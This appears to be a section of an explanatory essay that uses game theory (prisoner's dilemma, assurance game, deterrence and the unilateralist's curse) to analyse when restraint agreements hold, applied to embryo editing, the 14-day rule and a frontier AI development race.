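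In November 2024 the British regulator proposed extending the limit from 14 days to 28. The stem cell society had changed its own guideline through a committee, but the regulator cannot license research beyond 14 days unless Parliament amends the Act.

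## When incentives let an agreement hold

The New York team that stopped growing embryos before day 14 had little reason to worry about its closest rivals, because British law held them to the same limit. People find it easier to hold back when they know their competitors will too. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps explain when that knowledge is enough to restrain them.

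### Two games that look alike

In an assurance game, each party prefers to hold back if the others do. In a prisoner's dilemma, each party gains by proceeding no matter what the others do, even though all would be better off if everyone held back.

The same situation can produce either game. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries developing AI that can replace people at most tasks. Each country chooses a normal or an accelerated pace. The first to succeed wins a larger prize than the second, and a country that accelerates is more likely to beat a slower rival. But if either accelerates, both face a greater risk of catastrophe.

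Suppose the first prize is worth 10 and the second 2. At equal speeds, each country has a 50% chance of coming first, while a country that accelerates alone has a 75% chance. If the added danger lowers each country's payoff by 1, the average payoffs are as follows, with Country 1's first.

| Danger costs 1 | Country 2 holds back | Country 2 accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1 holds back | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
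| Country 1 accelerates | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

These payoffs create a prisoner's dilemma. If Country 2 holds back, Country 1 gets 7 by accelerating and 6 by holding back. If Country 2 accelerates, Country 1 gets 5 by accelerating and 3 by holding back. The same is true for Country 2, so both accelerate and get 5 each, although each would get 6 if both held back. A joint statement cannot prevent this, because a country that believes its rival's promise still does better by accelerating.

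If the added danger costs each country 3, the payoffs make an assurance game.

| Danger costs 3 | Country 2 holds back | Country 2 accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1 holds back | 6, 6 | 1, 5 |
| Country 1 accelerates | 5, 1 | 3, 3 |

If its rival holds back, a country now earns 5 by accelerating and 6 by holding back too. A public statement can be enough for both to hold back if each country believes the other means it. But a country that expects its rival to accelerate will also accelerate, because 3 is better than 1, so mistrust alone can start a race.

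The game changes when the harm from the danger is 2. Accelerating alone raises a country's chance of coming first by 25 percentage points, and first place is worth 8 more than second, so the country gains an average of 0.25 × 8 = 2. In general, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma if (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c, where x is the slower country's chance of coming first, A and B are the first and second prizes, and c is the harm from the danger.

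*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) points out that the assurance game, which it calls a Stag Hunt, is easier to solve than a prisoner's dilemma. Any change to the payoffs that solves a prisoner's dilemma also solves an assurance game, but trust alone solves only the assurance game.

### How a warning could change the game

Whether the parties face a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game depends on how dangerous they think the technology is. Scientists could therefore turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game by persuading governments that the danger is greater than they had assumed.

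*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an online essay by a philosophy teacher, calculates how likely a catastrophe must be before a country no longer benefits from building superintelligence while its rival holds back. Suppose the country gains 1 if it keeps control of the superintelligence, and everyone loses k if it does not. If p is the probability of catastrophe, the country can expect to gain from building only when p is below 1 ÷ (1 + k). This threshold is 10% if catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

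According to the essay, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the probability of catastrophe at 10% or more. By the same formula, someone who puts it at 2% would prefer a joint halt only if they thought catastrophe was at least 49 times as bad as winning is good. One reader objected that the people in charge may value winning more than this suggests, because they hope superintelligence will let them live much longer.

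Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, also conclude that a race to build such systems is an assurance game. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, are less definite. In their model, each of two states either pauses or races, and a racing state that wins has a 15% chance of losing control. For evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest with little technical uncertainty, their formulas give three results:

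- Both states race if catastrophe costs less than about 1.6 times the value of a safe win.
- They are in an assurance game if it costs between about 1.6 and 8.9 times as much.
- Above that, each state would pause even if the other raced.

Roussel and colleagues cite the pause letter and the extinction statement as evidence that people think the danger is growing. They also argue that experts' warnings triggered rapid political action, but their evidence is mainly that the action followed the warnings. Two of them are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter.

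### Which game each field is in

Parties in both games race if they expect their rivals to, so racing does not show which game they are in. They would also rather everyone held back than everyone raced, so calls for joint restraint don't show it either. Better evidence would be what a party does when it knows that its rivals have stopped and that nobody will punish it for continuing. The biologists who kept to the voluntary halt before Asilomar behaved like players in an assurance game.

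Most fertility clinics probably face neither an assurance game nor a prisoner's dilemma over embryo editing. The procedure is risky and few patients need it, so clinics would hold back even if a competitor went ahead. If clinics started planning edited pregnancies only after a rival had done so, that would suggest an assurance game. A prisoner's dilemma would be more likely if several clinics prepared such pregnancies while confident that the others were waiting. He Jiankui had an incentive to go ahead while everyone else held back, because only then could he be first. Safer techniques and paying customers could give many more people a reason to go ahead.

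The evidence on frontier AI is mixed. On 6 December 2026 Amodei said that the American industry should pause only as part of a global move that included China, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does too* (2026). He also wanted the pause to be verifiable (Betz, *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, 2026). A player in an assurance game would have these preferences, but a company in a prisoner's dilemma would also have good reason to express them, because it would benefit if its rivals stopped.

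Actions that require a company to give something up are more informative. Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to giving outside evaluators offices, access badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry over calls for a coordinated AI slowdown* (2026). Amodei writes that Anthropic has begun working with the evaluators. A company that meant to cheat on a joint limit would be reluctant to let in people who could report it. Anthropic has also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to help build the next one. Amodei wants the law to impose a much longer wait on every developer, so he seems willing to accept more delay if his rivals face it too. If so, Anthropic would not rather race than see everyone slow down, but its preferences could still fit either game.

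The heads of the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. But other companies and countries may have different preferences. David Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed a coordinated slowdown, and Amodei thought the chances of China joining a pause were "very low". If one strong competitor prefers to race whatever the others do, the others may have to race too, even if they would have kept an agreement among themselves.

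Anthropic's delay until January comes close to testing which of the two games applies. Rivals would be behaving as in a prisoner's dilemma if they used the time to get ahead, and as in an assurance game if they matched the delay. As of 7 December, they had known about the delay for only a week.

### When a penalty is enough

A party that would gain by proceeding holds back if the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection is greater than the gain.

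Suppose a clinic would gain 10 from a forbidden procedure and the penalty is 30. If the chance of detection is 0.2, the expected penalty is 0.2 × 30 = 6, which is less than 10, so the clinic goes ahead. If the chance is 0.5, the expected penalty is 15 and the clinic holds back. The expected penalty equals the gain when the chance of detection is one in three. If inspectors could not raise that chance above 0.2, the penalty would have to be more than 50 to deter the clinic.

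This calculation assumes that the clinic cares only about its average outcome and keeps its gain when caught. If it also loses the gain, a one-in-four chance of detection is enough to make the expected penalty equal the expected gain. The calculation also assumes that detection always leads to punishment, which is often untrue.

A scientist who wants fame plans to reveal the work eventually, so the size of the penalty matters more than the chance of detection. Inspections matter more for a clinic that wants paying customers, because it can keep its work quiet. In AI, California's $1 million fine cannot by itself deter a violation worth more than that, even if the state detects every one.

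Rivals can also punish a country that breaks an agreement by ending their own restraint. Abraham and colleagues considered two countries that repeatedly choose their pace. Both hold back until one accelerates, and then both accelerate permanently. If we apply this to the prisoner's dilemma above and ignore any profits made before the new technology arrives, a country that breaks the agreement gets an average of 7 when the technology arrives before its rival can respond and 5 when it arrives later.

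If the chance of such an early arrival is 20%, breaking the agreement is worth 5.4 on average, less than the 6 from keeping it. If the chance is 70%, breaking the agreement is worth 6.4, so the country breaks it. The threat of retaliation therefore weakens as the technology gets closer.

### One defector among many

Even if nearly everyone holds back, one party may still proceed. If each of n independent parties proceeds with probability p, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With 20 parties and a 5% chance for each, this is about 64%. Even a statement persuasive enough to cut each party's chance to 1% would leave about an 18% chance that at least one proceeds.

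*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that a harmful project can go ahead even if everyone wants only the common good. Each person estimates the project's value with some error, and the project goes ahead if anyone thinks it worthwhile. In one example, the true value is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Each person then has about a 16% chance of wrongly thinking the project worthwhile, and with four people, the chance that at least one does is about 50%.

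To avoid the curse, people can share their evidence, hold a vote or require a higher estimated value before acting alone. They can also defer to an institution, but national laws may only shift the problem from individuals to countries, because the country with the most favourable view of the project is the most likely to allow it. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to the group might have stopped Daniel Ellsberg from leaking the Pentagon Papers, the secret American history of the Vietnam War. Such deference could also discourage a scientist from exposing an experiment that colleagues have kept quiet about.

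The same arithmetic applies when any one party can block an agreement, as it can in the talks on autonomous weapons. If 20 countries must all consent to a treaty and each has an independent 5% chance of refusing, the treaty has about a 64% chance of failing.

The formula assumes that the parties decide independently, but often they do not. Scientists read the same papers, so an encouraging result can make many of them more likely to proceed at once. Suppose each of the 20 parties has a 1% chance of proceeding if the latest evidence is discouraging and a 9% chance if it is encouraging, and that both kinds of evidence are equally likely. Each party's average chance is still 5%, but the chance of at least one attempt falls from 64% to about 52%, because attempts are now concentrated in the cases where the evidence is encouraging.

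Parties also react to one another. A scandal can make other scientists more cautious, while an AI company that speeds up gives its rivals a reason to do the same. The formula can still give the chance of a first breach, but not how many more will follow.

### Influence without penalties

The game models take what each party wants as given. Two theories from international relations offer possible explanations of how experts and campaigners can change what governments want.

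In *Introduction*, the opening article of a journal issue on expert influence, Haas (1992) argued that governments facing an unfamiliar technical problem may not know where their interests lie, so they turn to specialists. Haas called a network of such specialists an epistemic community if its members share values, beliefs about causes, standards of evidence and a policy aim. The theory predicts that experts have most influence when officials are uncertain, and that their influence lasts if they gain positions in ministries and international organisations. Russia's health ministry, which relied on the World Health Organization's position on edited embryos, fits this prediction.

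AI researchers fit the definition less well because they disagree so much about how likely a catastrophe is. But experts may not need to agree on everything. In *The emergence of cooperation*, Adler (1992) described the American experts behind nuclear arms control as several factions with common opponents.

The main objection to the theory is that powerful governments can ignore experts. Haas accepted that experts' influence depends strongly on how power is distributed between countries. The evidence is also rather limited. Cross (2013) complained in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* that the theory had hardly developed since 1992 and that most research focused on groups of scientists. Much of it was single case studies, which cannot show how often governments ignored equally united experts.

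*International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) describes how norms, or shared standards of proper behaviour, spread in three stages. Campaigners first persuade some governments, which adopt the norm for domestic reasons. Once enough have done so, others follow under international pressure in a "cascade". Finally, people come to take the norm for granted.

This theory predicts that late adopters will include countries where hardly anyone has asked for the rule. Burundi may be an example. Its restriction on genetic manipulation resembles a Congolese guideline, though the norm that spread there was not the one from the summit.

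Critics object that the argument is circular. *Finnemore and Sikkink*, a set of study notes on adambrown.info, gives the example of explaining slavery by a belief that slavery was appropriate, when the main evidence for that belief is slavery itself. Similarly, the absence of edited babies cannot both prove that a norm exists and be explained by that norm. The excuses people make are better evidence, because someone who claims official approval for a forbidden experiment evidently expects others to object.

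### Five conditions for an agreement to hold

The models support five conditions that make an agreement more likely to hold.

| Condition | Model that supports it | Why it helps |
|---|---|---|
| A specific act | Assurance game | Parties can reassure one another only if they agree on what holding back means |
| Visible breaches | Assurance game and deterrence | Parties can check that others are holding back, and the expected penalty rises |
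| Few parties | Single-defector calculation | At 5% each, the chance of at least one breach is about 10% with two parties and 64% with 20 |
| A body able to impose a cost | Prisoner's dilemma and deterrence | A penalty can make holding back the better choice |
| A tolerable alternative | Deterrence | The gain from a breach is smaller, so a smaller expected penalty is enough |

Weak enforcement can be enough when there is an acceptable alternative. In the clinic example, a detection chance of 0.2 and a penalty of 30 gave an expected penalty of 6, which was too small to outweigh a gain of 10. If embryo testing gave most patients what they wanted, the clinic might gain only 5 from editing, and the same expected penalty would deter it.

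An agreement can sometimes hold without all five conditions. In an assurance game, a clearly defined act and visible breaches may be enough, because nobody wants to be the first to break the agreement. In a prisoner's dilemma, a regulator or the other parties must also penalize breaches.

Having few parties does not guarantee restraint either. Roussel and colleagues found that the temptation to race is strongest between two states of nearly equal ability. If the same is true of companies, the leading American AI developers will be strongly tempted to race because they are so close in ability.
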